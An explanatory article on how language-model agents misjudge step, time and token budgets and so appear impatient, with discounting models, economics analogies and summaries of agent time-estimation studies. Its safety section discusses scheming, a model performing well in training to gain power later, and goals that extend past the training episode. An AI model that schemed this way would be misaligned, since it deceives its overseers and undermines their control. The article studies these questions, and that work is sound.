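# How step, deadline and budget tracking failures make language-model agents look short-sighted

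## What steps, budgets and time preference mean for an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reasons about a task, calls software tools and reads the results, until it stops or is stopped. Such agents write code, search the web and run experiments, nearly always under a budget, which is a cap on the steps, tool calls, money, clock time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that one run may use. Agents often misjudge these limits or fail to act on them. Some quit with most of their time left, while others use up their budget early or pass over slow work that would have been worthwhile. This behaviour can look like a preference for the near term, an appearance called "apparent myopia" whatever its cause.

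In a typical case, presented here as a composite, an agent has ten hours and one fast graphics processor to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a mathematics test. After two hours it submits a model that does slightly better than the raw one, writes a closing message, and the run ends. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set agents tasks of this kind with a ten-hour limit, and some of the agents typically finished within two or three hours.

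An agent may stop with eight hours left for several reasons. It may give little weight to an improvement that would only arrive in hour seven. It may have estimated that its time was nearly up. It may be unable to plan several hours of experiments, and so find nothing worth starting. Or it may have judged the work finished. Each of these would leave the same log, with a submission at the two-hour mark and nothing after it.

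### The loop and where the limits sit

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. Rank and colleagues, who call the harness a "scaffold", describe a loop in which it gives the model the text so far, extracts any tool calls from the reply, runs them, and appends the results before the next pass. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same kind of loop at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

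An agent's run normally ends when the model responds without calling a tool. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives the example of a bug fix that takes four turns. The first three contain tool calls, such as an edit to a file and a rerun of the tests. The fourth contains only a sentence reporting that the tests pass, so the run ends. An agent that writes a progress report without a tool call therefore also ends its run, even if the report lists what it will do next. Some harnesses override this. The one in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) automatically resumes the session if the agent finishes before using 95% of its working time and still has test submissions left.

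Most limits are in the harness too, and they count different things. A step cap counts passes through the agent's loop. One pass may include several tool calls, so twenty steps can mean far more than twenty calls. Harnesses also differ on what counts as a step. The research agent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) has a cap of 20 rounds, excluding its final write-up. Anthropic's toolkit counts the final reply, so a run that reaches the cap before replying ends with an error and no answer. A cap on tool calls often covers only one resource-intensive tool. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, the agent may submit its work for evaluation a fixed number of times, and a request beyond that limit ends the session.

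Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets* distinguishes two limits on tokens. A hard limit applies to the output of each request and cuts the text off wherever it is. An advisory budget covers the whole agent loop, and the model may exceed it when stopping partway through an action would be worse than finishing it.

The context window is another kind of limit. It is all the text a model can refer to while it writes a reply, including the reply itself, and Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent can fill the window by making hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message. The harness can then summarise the older text and continue the run, but the summary may leave out details such as a deadline. Rank and colleagues suspect that a rule dropped out of the context in one of their runs, where the agent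 acknowledged the rule, worked for hours and then broke it.

A ten-hour limit can mean ten hours of elapsed time or ten hours of work. The harness in *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, enforces deadlines of 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. An agent that overruns by more than a small grace period fails with a timeout, even if its submission file already exists. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* uses a clock that pauses while the agent waits for an evaluation.

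Steps, time and money do not convert into one another. One run that Rank and colleagues print in condensed form took 104 turns, nine hours and twenty minutes, and $4.62 in model fees. A training job in that run took only eight turns, but it ran for more than five and a half hours and still had another nine hours to go when it timed out. By then, more than half of the time budget was gone.

### What the model can see

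A language model has no internal clock and can account for a limit only if the limit appears in its context. Turn caps, spending caps and hard timeouts are set in the harness, so unless someone also writes them into the prompt, the model has no information about them until the run is cut off.

The simplest way for developers to tell a model about a limit is to state it once, at the start. The PostTrainBench prompt states the maximum number of hours and that the agent can run a small script, `timer.sh`, to check how much time remains. In the two-hour run above, the agent therefore had the deadline in its prompt but had to run the script to see how much time was left. An agent that never runs the script has to guess from other hints in its context.

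A budget counter is a message, repeated during the run, that shows how much the agent has used and how much remains, so the agent doesn't have to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, receive the size of their context window at the start and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. The newer task budgets work similarly but cover the whole loop, with a countdown that updates as the model writes. Both count tokens, so the agent in the ten-hour run could not have learned the time from either.

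Counters can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that if a developer's software summarises the conversation between requests, the countdown resets to the full total unless the software passes on the amount actually left. The agent would then pace itself sensibly, but by a false number. A tracking failure is a wrong estimate of what the agent has used or has left, or a failure to keep any estimate. In this case, the developer's software would be at fault rather than the model.

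Even with a correct counter, an agent still has to judge how much the remaining work will take. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days to produce a research paper. The agents could check their own usage, and the instructions encouraged them to use what was left. They still rushed the exploratory phase and finished hours early, with papers that fell short of their own standard. The researchers think the agents had little intuitive grasp of what the limits meant, especially the time limit.

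### Preference, belief and skill

Time preference is how much less an agent values an outcome because it comes later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, give the standard formula. An option pays a reward *r* after a delay *t*, and its value to the agent is

V = λ(t) · r

where λ(t) is a weight that depends on the delay. The simplest weight shrinks value by the same proportion at every step. That proportion is the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that λ(t) = γ^t. At γ = 1 the agent is fully patient. At γ = 0.9 per hour, a gain of ten points that arrives in five hours counts as 10 × 0.9^5, or about 5.9 points today. At γ = 0.5 it counts as 0.3, and an agent with that discount factor would be right, by its own lights, to hand in early if further work carried even a small cost. (Researchers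 usually model people with a hyperbolic curve, which drops fast over short delays and then flattens. Which curve suits language models is an open question.)

An agent's perceived horizon, which is separate from its time preference, is the number of steps or amount of time it acts as if it has left. This may be longer or shorter than the true horizon. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that a horizon constrains planning whatever the agent prefers, since choosing an action that cannot take effect before the deadline makes no sense. A perfectly patient agent with a perceived horizon of ten minutes will skip a six-hour training job, which is the right choice given that horizon. In some settings, a mistaken horizon and a low discount factor produce identical choices.

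An agent's planning horizon is how many steps ahead it can work out the consequences of its actions. This is a skill, so an agent may have the correct time and put full weight on the final score, yet be able to plan only its next edit and not a sequence of experiments that would use the remaining eight hours well.

Asking what would change the agent's behaviour helps identify why it quit. If it thought time was short, an accurate clock should keep it working. If it could not plan, the clock will not help much, but a ready-made schedule might. If it puts little weight on later gains, it will still hand in its work at two hours, even with both. Here, "belief" means an estimate that steers the agent's actions and that new information can correct, and "preference" means a ranking of outcomes that stays the same once the estimates are right. The agent does not need beliefs or wants in the full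 human sense for these distinctions to apply.

The remaining case is an agent that stops because it believes its work is finished, which we can call a completion stop. This stop also rests on a belief, but one about the task, so a clock might not help. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Horizon Scaling* that agents tend to stop just after they submit something, and that their final messages mostly claim completion and rarely mention the time. This fits a completion stop, but it would also fit a habit of stopping after a submission without really judging the work. The final messages alone cannot distinguish the two.

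Some relevant beliefs are about the harness. Rank and colleagues added a line to their prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the agent can start a background job and wrongly assume that the job will finish after the run has ended. An agent with that belief may quit early because it expects the later result, but in the log it looks indifferent to the future.

### Why the cause matters for safety

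Some arguments about AI risk depend on how far into the future a model's goals extend. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether a model might perform well in training as a way to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He puts the probability at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model that has somewhat more than human ability, understands its own situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time. Scheming requires, among other things, a goal that extends beyond the "episode", which Carlsmith defines as the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the episode cannot exceed six months, because no later consequence influenced a change to the model. The episode may be much shorter, and it need not match the unit that developers call an episode, such as one game of chess.

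A model's goals can still extend beyond the episode. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might come to want coins within the ten minutes, or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect either result. Goals do not have time limits by default, and a model with five minutes to solve a problem may still want it solved once the five minutes are up. However, training penalises a model whenever it gives up reward within the episode for something later.

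Real impatience would be good news, because a model that discounted everything steeply enough would have no reason to bide its time. At γ = 0.9 per hour, for example, a payoff one week away keeps about one fifty-millionth of its value. But impatience about a test score need not carry over to the model's other goals. Carlsmith also points to people who discount the future only to the extent that it is uncertain or beyond their influence, and who still care about it just as much. An agent that expects its run to end at any moment could behave the same way.

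An agent's early quitting is evidence about its goals only if those goals cause it. If the agent quits early because it has miscounted its steps or time, an accurate counter or clock may fix the problem without changing its goals. Clocks and counters are ordinary product features, so a developer who was reassured by short-sighted behaviour, taking it as a sign of short-range goals, could lose that reassurance when a software update adds one.

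The misreading can also do direct harm, because a developer who mistakes a miscount for impatience may retrain the agent to put more weight on distant outcomes. Carlsmith considers avoiding training that pushes models toward longer-term goals than developers intended a basic first step in preventing misalignment. This retraining would push the agent in that direction to correct a problem that a timer might have fixed.

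Models may not think in calendar time at all. During training, the natural unit might be simulated steps, tokens, or clicks and keystrokes, with a hundred or so per task. Training can pause, simulations can run at different speeds, and a user may take a day to reply. Carlsmith sees no clear way to translate a budget in such units into hours and days, and takes this uncertainty as a reason to expect more goals that extend past the episode. The uncertainty also makes testing harder. Carlsmith suggests training models on episodes of various lengths and measuring how far ahead their concern extends, but adds that some of these experiments may need models with enough sense of time to weigh a few coins now against more coins later. An agent that wrongly believes the run is about to end will take the coins now, however much it values the later ones.

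## How a wrong count produces the same choices as impatience

A wrong step count can make a patient agent look impatient in a simple investment problem. An agent with 20 steps left must decide now whether to give up 3 units of reward for something that returns 1 unit at every later step, such as a script that speeds up the rest of its work. A fully patient agent with a correct count expects 20 units back and accepts.

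Suppose the same patient agent wrongly believes that only 2 steps remain. It expects to get 2 back, so it declines. Another agent knows that 20 steps remain but has a discount factor of 0.7 per step. It values the payoffs at 0.7 + 0.7^2 + … + 0.7^20, or about 2.33, so it declines too, and the two refusals would look identical in a log.

### The break-even curve

An agent with discount factor γ and perceived horizon H values the payoffs at

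γ + γ^2 + … + γ^H = γ(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

or simply at H when γ = 1. It is indifferent when this sum equals the price of 3. Solving for H gives the perceived horizon at which it breaks even:

H = ln(1 − 3(1 − γ)/γ) / ln γ

| Discount factor per step | Break-even perceived horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | about 3.8 steps |
| 0.8 | about 6.2 steps |
| 0.76 | about 10.7 steps |
| 0.75 or below | none |

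The curve rises steeply near 0.75 because an endless stream of payoffs is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is exactly 3 at γ = 0.75. At that discount factor, any finite stream is worth less than 3, so the agent declines no matter how long it expects the run to last.

A refusal shows only that the agent's horizon is shorter than the break-even figure for its γ. An observer who assumes a correct count will conclude that γ is below about 0.75, while one who assumes full patience will conclude that the agent thinks it has fewer than 3 steps left. Both may be wrong. An agent with γ = 0.8 that believes 6 steps remain values the payoffs at 2.95 and declines. It would accept if it had the true count, which would raise its valuation to 3.95, or if it were fully patient with the same wrong count, which would raise it to 6. The agent refuses because it is both mildly impatient and wrong about the count, so neither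 can be singled out as the cause.

Acceptance is weak evidence too. A patient agent that believes 4 steps remain will invest, although it has lost track of 16.

Further offers can distinguish some of these agents. Suppose an agent can give up 0.1 now for a single payoff of 1 at the fifth step. The agent with γ = 0.7 values that payoff at about 0.17 and accepts. The patient agent that expects only 2 steps thinks the payoff will never arrive, and declines. This test works only because an agent that believes in a fixed stopping point gives full weight to everything before that point and none to anything after it. A belief about risk can match a discount factor much more closely.

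### Expecting the run to end early

A fully patient agent might know that the cap is 20 steps but expect a 30% chance, at each step, that something ends the run, such as a harness crash or the user closing the window. The chance that the run survives to step *k* is 0.7^k, so a payoff of 1 at that step has an expected value of 0.7^k. These are the same weights that the agent with γ = 0.7 uses. Both agents therefore value the investment at 2.33 and agree on every other offer whose payoffs depend on the run continuing, so an observer can't use such offers to tell them apart.

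Economists have long modelled human mortality this way. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, multiplied the value of consumption at each future date by the probability of being alive then and by a separate discount for time preference. An observer can infer only the product of these two factors from such choices. For an agent with a chance *q* of losing the run at each step, the product is γ(1 − q) per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 that expects a risk of about 22% per step therefore makes the same choices as the two agents above.

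The risk itself may be uncertain. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains an argument that Sozou published in 1998. If the agent knows the rate at which runs end, its survival curve is exponential, and so is its discounting. If it is unsure of the rate and spreads its belief over possible rates in an exponential distribution with mean *k*, averaging over them gives a survival chance of

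1 / (1 + kt)

at delay *t*. This is the hyperbolic curve that researchers usually fit to human impatience, and here it comes from a patient agent. The uncertainty can also reverse a decision. With a rate known to be 0.3 per step, the 20 payoffs are worth about 2.85 and the agent declines. With an uncertain rate that averages 0.3, they are worth about 6.1 and it accepts, because the rate may be low, and in that case the later payoffs are likely to arrive.

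The comparison with mortality fits language-model agents imperfectly in two ways. First, a step cap cannot end the run before the last step and always ends it then, so a constant risk describes crashes and impatient users better than caps. Second, an agent's work may outlast its run, whereas people cannot consume after death. If the script stays on the user's machine and keeps saving time, an agent that cares about the user should not discount those savings for the risk that its own run ends. An agent that discounts them anyway is making a different mistake, about what its payoffs depend on.

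An agent can be right to expect an early end. If a harness really fails at 30% of steps, 2.33 is the correct value for the investment, and an agent that declines it has tracked its situation well.

### Which way each error points

The same investment shows what different tracking failures look like from outside.

| Failure | What happens in the example | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating what is left | The agent believes 2 steps remain when 20 do, and declines | Impatience |
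| Overestimating what is left | The agent believes 20 steps remain when 2 do, pays 3 and gets 2 back | Too much patience, or carelessness about deadlines |
| Ignoring a cap | The agent has 6 to spend in the whole run, buys the first two investments on offer, and cannot afford a better one later | Early overspending, as if later steps hardly mattered |

Overestimates are easier to spot than underestimates. If the count were right, only an agent with a discount factor γ of about 1.3 or more would give up 3 for two payoffs of 1. That would mean valuing things more the later they come, so an observer who knows the true count and the payoffs will suspect an error. An underestimate can look like a γ of 0.7, which is an ordinary value to infer. Observers will therefore tend to notice when an agent counts too high, but mistake counting too low for a character trait.

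The directions in the table hold for an investment, where the work comes before the payoff, if the agent cannot delay that work. They can change if it can. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2019), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, study people who overestimate their future free time and so postpone unpleasant work. Economists usually attribute such delay to present bias, an extra preference for the immediate present over all later times, but overestimating the time available produces it too. An agent that leaves its write-up to the last ten minutes may also have overestimated how much time it would have.

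### Noisy forecasts and hard sums

A patient agent can also look impatient when it knows how many steps are left but cannot see clearly what they will bring. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model a decision-maker with no time preference who receives an unbiased but noisy signal of what each future event is worth. The further off the event, the noisier the signal. A sensible decision-maker trusts a noisy signal less and leans towards the average for events of that kind. If that average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the average estimate of an event truly worth *u* at delay *t* is

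u / (1 + αt)

where α is the variance added per unit of delay divided by the variance of such events in general. This is the hyperbola of Sozou's argument again, though nobody in the model fears that the future will be cut short. With α = 1, the payoffs in the investment example look worth about 2.65 on average, and a typical patient agent declines.

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the effect with a driver who sees a distant pothole. Swerving now means a loss of 2 and hitting the hole means a later loss of 4, but most potholes are minor and this one is hard to make out. They assume that the average pothole causes a loss of 1 and that the noise variance is nine times the variance among potholes. Drivers then estimate the loss from this hole at 1.3 on average and drive on. Someone who could see the hole clearly might think the driver cared little about the next few seconds.

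Their most relevant result here concerns what an observer can recover from people's choices. They imagine a "confused social scientist" who watches many choices between earlier and later rewards, knows the true value of every reward, and fits a standard model in which people discount the future. The scientist recovers a discount function equal to the curve above, even though the people do not discount at all. Collecting more choices of the same kind makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

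Discounting that comes from poor foresight, unlike a fixed taste for early rewards, should shrink when forecasts improve and disappear with perfect information. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task. The same monkeys discounted very little in a foraging task with comparable timing. A fixed taste would not depend so heavily on how the task was presented.

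The model applies only in part to language-model agents. Its noise is in estimates of what future events are worth, whereas an agent that miscounts may know exactly what each step is worth and be wrong about how many there are. The model also assumes that signals are unbiased and that the decision-maker weighs them correctly, and neither is guaranteed in a language model. If an agent habitually guesses low, its errors will not average out over many runs. Leaning towards the average also does not always lower the value placed on future events. An event that is worse than average looks better when it is further away, so an agent used to experiments that succeed might overrate a poor one that finishes in five hours.

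Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, study how the difficulty of valuing delayed money affects people's choices, which typically follow a hyperbolic curve. To test whether time preference causes this pattern, they also used tasks with no waiting, where valuing an immediate payment required the same repeated shrinking of a sum as valuing a delayed one. Time preference cannot affect the value of money that arrives at once, yet nearly the same hyperbolic pattern appeared. Making the problems more complex strengthened the pattern, which was also associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own answers.

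Their finding concerns the shape of the discount curve, so people may still have some genuine impatience in addition to the errors. The comparison is attractive for agents because the problem with no delay has a known right answer. But a language model can write out a long sum or run code, so it may not have the difficulty with arithmetic that people do. Its training data probably also includes a good deal about human discounting, so it could reproduce the familiar curve from memory in both tasks. Matching answers, which in people point to difficulty with the arithmetic, would then show imitation.

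### Forgetting, and what reminders can test

*On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2014) models a person who must choose when to do a task that takes effort now and pays off later. Someone who remembers the task one day will remember it the next with probability ρ, and a forgotten task stays forgotten, so the probability of still remembering it after *m* days is ρ^m. When planning, the person weights an opportunity to act *m* days away by ρ^m δ^m, where δ is the ordinary discount factor. The probability of remembering therefore multiplies the discount factor, as the probability of survival does in Yaari's model.

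This weight applies to the chance to act. In Ericson's model, the reward arrives after the person has done the task, whether or not they still remember it. If the investment in the running example pays out automatically, a forgetful agent should still buy it. If the agent has to collect each payoff with a separate action and expects a 30% chance of forgetting at every step, the investment is again worth 2.33. People who know that they forget also have a reason to act at once, which looks like diligence, but many don't know it. Ericson cites an earlier experiment in which people's choices implied at least a 75% chance that they would remember to claim a delayed payment, but about half did.

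Haushofer (2014), in *The Cost of Keeping Track*, asks whether forgetting can look like present bias. Suppose a cheque is worth 100 units of satisfaction today. Over a two-week wait, ordinary discounting reduces that to 90, and the bother of keeping track of the cheque takes off another 20, leaving 70. An observer who ignores the bother will infer far more impatience than there is. With a bill, the same bother leads the person to pay early, because paying today takes away 100 units, while paying in two weeks takes away 90 plus the 20 for keeping track. Impatience alone would have led the person to put the bill off, so choices about losses can help distinguish the two explanations in a way that choices about gains can't.

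Completion dates alone are poor evidence of present bias or forgetting. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulated people facing deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60, with a penalty for missing each one. They then added a present bias that cut the weight of all future costs to 0.8, and adjusted how much effort the task took. The daily completion rates were so close to the originals that no realistic dataset could separate them. Forgetting changed the rates somewhat more, but the researchers doubt that this difference would be detectable in practice either. Records of when agents submit their work have the same weakness.

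Reminders offer a better test because a reminder should matter only to someone who has forgotten. Heffetz and colleagues point to their study of New York City parking tickets, in which the timing of reminder letters varied for reasons unrelated to the recipients. If the timing of payments shifts with the letters, some people had forgotten. The test requires that the reminder be unexpected. Ericson shows that people who expect a reminder can wait for it, so announcing one in advance may cause the delay being studied. A lack of response proves less, since a present-biased person may read the letter, put off paying, and forget again. A calibration exercise in the later published version, Ericson (2017), shows that assuming perfect memory biases researchers' estimates of present bias.

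Agents forget differently from the people in these models. A deadline stays in an agent's context until the harness drops or summarises it, rather than fading a little each day, and the agent may fail to use it even while it is there in full. An agent can also lose the deadline but keep the task, whereas Ericson's people forget the whole task. A letter about a parking ticket adds nothing new for a person who remembers the ticket, but a message that seven hours remain may affect even an agent that had the time right, because the agent may take it as a request to keep working. A change in behaviour after such a message is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than a late payment that follows a late letter.

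### Agents trained without a clock

A version of this problem occurs in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) examines agents whose training runs stop after a fixed time but whose observations do not include the time left. Such an agent may be unable to tell a moment early in the run from one just before the end.

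Suppose training offers the investment equally often with anywhere from 1 to 20 steps left. A patient agent that can see how many steps are left learns that the investment is worth exactly that number, while one that cannot see this learns a single average value of 10.5. The second agent undervalues the investment at the start of a run, and with one step left it gives up 3 to get back 1. Adding the remaining time to the agent's observations solves this.

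A different fault appears when the time limit exists only to make training convenient and the real task continues past it. If every training run stops two steps after the offer, and the learning rule treats the stop as the end of all rewards, the agent learns that the investment is worth 2. It will then keep declining the investment even in a run of 20 steps. The remedy, called bootstrapping, is to add the agent's own estimate of the rewards that would have followed whenever a time limit ends a run.

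Agents without a clock often still do fairly well. Pardo and colleagues suggest that some time limits are so long that agents rarely reach them, and that some observations contain clues to the time. A language-model agent has plenty of clues, such as the length of its own transcript. It can also read a stated limit that it never met in training, whereas a conventional agent trained without a time input cannot use one added later. The comparison with conventional agents holds best for language models trained by reinforcement learning on capped runs. These models could learn to wrap up early and keep doing so even when the prompt states a generous limit, and an observer would have trouble telling that habit from a preference.

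### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the general structure these cases share. It splits an agent into a reward function, which ranks outcomes, and a planner, which turns that ranking into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same ones. The refusal to invest in the running example fits a patient reward function with a planner that miscounts. It also fits a sound planner with a reward function that favours early payoffs, or with one that ranks declining investments above everything else. It even fits a reward function that favours investing with a planner that reliably does the opposite.

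Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, "it wants to do exactly what it does, and plans perfectly" takes hardly more description than the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with sensible goals and particular human-like mistakes, is likely to be longer. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

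This is less discouraging for language models than for people, since a researcher can rerun the same agent from the same point with one line of the prompt changed, and can also read its written reasoning. But the argument covers an agent's behaviour in every possible situation, including its response to an added clock. Suppose an agent declines the investment, learns that 20 steps remain, and then accepts. Calling this a corrected miscount assumes that the message changed the agent's estimate of the steps left but not its ranking of outcomes. The earlier definitions of belief and preference include that assumption, and later experiments rely on it when they use manipulations to distinguish a wrong count from impatience. The assumption is hard to dispute when the message only states how many steps remain.

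## How well agents estimate the time and tokens they have used and still need

The miscounts in the investment example were hypothetical. Real agents' errors range from a few per cent to a factor of ten or more, depending heavily on what is in the agent's context.

### Clues to elapsed time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) notes that language models learn from training text how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own generation speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another.

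Agents have more evidence about time than chatbots do, because their tools leave traces of it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports such evidence in every agent transcript searched. Test reports included running times, file listings and logs included dates, and the agents had written remarks such as "this should take about ten minutes". An agent can work out how much time has passed between an early file listing and a later one by comparing their dates.

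The amount of text is another clue. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models infer the passage of time from it, which they call the token-time hypothesis. In their notation,

T_wall = T_tok × V

where T_wall is clock time, T_tok is the number of tokens and V is the number of seconds per token. For a model's own output, V is fairly steady. For a user's messages it varies enormously, since someone may think for ten minutes over one line or paste in a long document in a second. Tool calls break the link too, as in the PostTrainBench run where a few turns of training took hours.

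Wang and colleagues showed each of six open-weight models 300 pairs of chatbot replies, explained that the same system had written both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when they also received the token counts. The researchers then added false timestamps, under which the longer reply had taken less time, and counted an answer as right if it matched the timestamps. Two models trained to reason at length scored 94% and 99%. Two other large models scored 40% and 49%, and two small ones 13% and 16%, so these four mostly judged by length despite the timestamps. All six models are now old, and comparing two finished texts is easier than judging one's own progress. Still, an agent that relies on length in this way would badly underestimate the time used by a training job that produces little text.

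### Looking back on a finished run

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how much agents depend on such clues. They tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent first completed 23 tasks with no time limit: ten reproductions of published research, ten difficult science questions, and three jobs at a computer terminal. The researchers then asked how many minutes each run had taken, twice in each of five conditions.

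| Condition | What the agent had when it answered |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Its finished session, its usual tools and a tool that reports elapsed time |
| Native | Its finished session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | Its finished session, with all tools turned off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session log, with no tools |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other time clues or the model's encrypted reasoning |

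The researchers expressed each error as a factor, so an estimate of twice or half the true time counts as 2. The elapsed-time tool made estimates almost exact, and the errors changed little across the next three conditions. When the researchers removed the time clues from the transcripts, Sol's typical error rose from 1.07 to 5.38, and those of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6. The agents had been relying on those clues and had little else on which to base an estimate.

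The science questions account for most of this jump in Sol and Astra. Without them, the typical errors on scrubbed transcripts were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. Scrubbing also removed the models' reasoning, which is most of the work on a science question, so the transcript may have held little beyond the question and the answer. Missing text, rather than missing timestamps, may therefore account for part of the increase in error. Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies in this condition, and the researchers had to ask again for a best guess.

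If the agent that quits two hours into a ten-hour run misjudged the elapsed time by a factor of 5.38, it would estimate either 22 minutes or nearly 11 hours, and the higher estimate would explain the early exit. With an error factor of 1.7, it would estimate at most about three hours and 24 minutes, and should be in no hurry. The error would be smaller still with ordinary tool logs in view, although most of the runs in this experiment were probably far shorter than two hours. Misjudged time is therefore a weak explanation for early quitting in a session full of timestamps. It is more plausible if the harness has summarised the older text, or if the tools print no times.

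Older models did worse without a clock. Garikaparthi gave GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models 68 short tasks, from a "hello world" program to a text-matching engine, and afterwards asked how long each reply had taken. GPT-4o reported an average of 42 seconds for replies that took 8. GPT-5 reported 32 seconds for replies that took 19. In another experiment, with six multi-step tasks and tools, GPT-4o failed four tasks after about ten minutes each and estimated between 1% and 5% of the true time. Its estimates were too high for the short replies and too low for the failed tasks, but they stayed well under a minute. This suggests that GPT-4o gave a standard guess about how long a reply takes and did not draw on any trace of the run itself.

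### Timestamps that models do not use

A model may have the right time in its context without acting on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents account for elapsed time when deciding to look something up again. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and asked people which action they preferred. They kept the 3,016 cases in which the preference was clear.

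Each of the 18 models received a score that averaged two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they did not. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time directly, so that models did not have to subtract, helped little. Most models responded to timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not people wanted a call. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces.

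A general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Training on the human preferences produced large gains in small open models, so training can reduce the failure.

TicToc does not measure time perception directly, because a model might register that three hours have passed and still disagree with the annotators about whether to check flight availability again. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result complicates the earlier suggestion that an accurate clock should keep an agent working if it quit because it thought time was short. If the clock changes nothing, the agent may have had no error to correct, or it may have ignored the clock, so a null result is weak evidence of a preference.

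### Counting steps and turns

There is less evidence on how well agents count steps than on how well they estimate time. Steps are harder to count in long runs. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, and its longest run took 1,978 turns. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has no built-in turn counter, so the model has to tally the messages in its context, read a number that the harness or the agent wrote down, or run a command that counts entries in a log. A tally of the context will be too low if the harness has summarised the early turns.

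Cheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence about how well agents estimate their usage. They found that models called tools more often in longer conversations, whether or not the models had timestamps. They suggest that models may use the number of turns as a rough sign of how old their information is. That would require some sense of a conversation's length, but not an exact count of its turns.

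The other comes from an early AgentTime study of 200 runs per harness, which tested how well the agents' estimates of runtime and the number of visible events in each transcript tracked true runtime. In Claude Code, the event count correlated with true runtime at 0.91 and the agents' estimates at 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. In Codex, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. Counting events therefore indicated runtime about as well as asking the agent did. This does not show that the agents were counting events, and neither result shows whether an agent with a cap of 200 steps can tell that it has reached step 150. There is thus less evidence for mistakes like the one in the investment example, where the agent believes that 2 steps remain when 20 do, than for comparable mistakes about time.

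### Predicting the cost of the rest of a task

In *BAGEN* (also titled *Towards Budget-Aware Agents*), Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately tested how well agents estimate what they still need to finish a task. They first let an agent attempt a task without a budget constraint and recorded every turn, what it used and the outcome. They then replayed the recording to the same model. At each turn except the last, they showed the model everything up to that point, a summary of what the run had used so far, and a budget. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound on what it still needed, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within the budget.

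Asking for estimates during a replay keeps them from adding to the total. It also means the experiment tests only how well the model predicts what it still needs, because the model is given its past use.

For runs that eventually succeeded, an interval from L to U earned the score

S = max(0, 1 − (U − L) / R) if L ≤ R ≤ U, and 0 otherwise

where R is the true remaining cost. An answer of "impossible" scored 0. Suppose that 1,000 tokens remained. An interval of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7. An interval of 600 to 950 would score 0 because it misses the true figure, and so would one of 400 to 1,600, because it is wider than the true figure itself. The researchers scored the judgement of whether the task was still possible separately.

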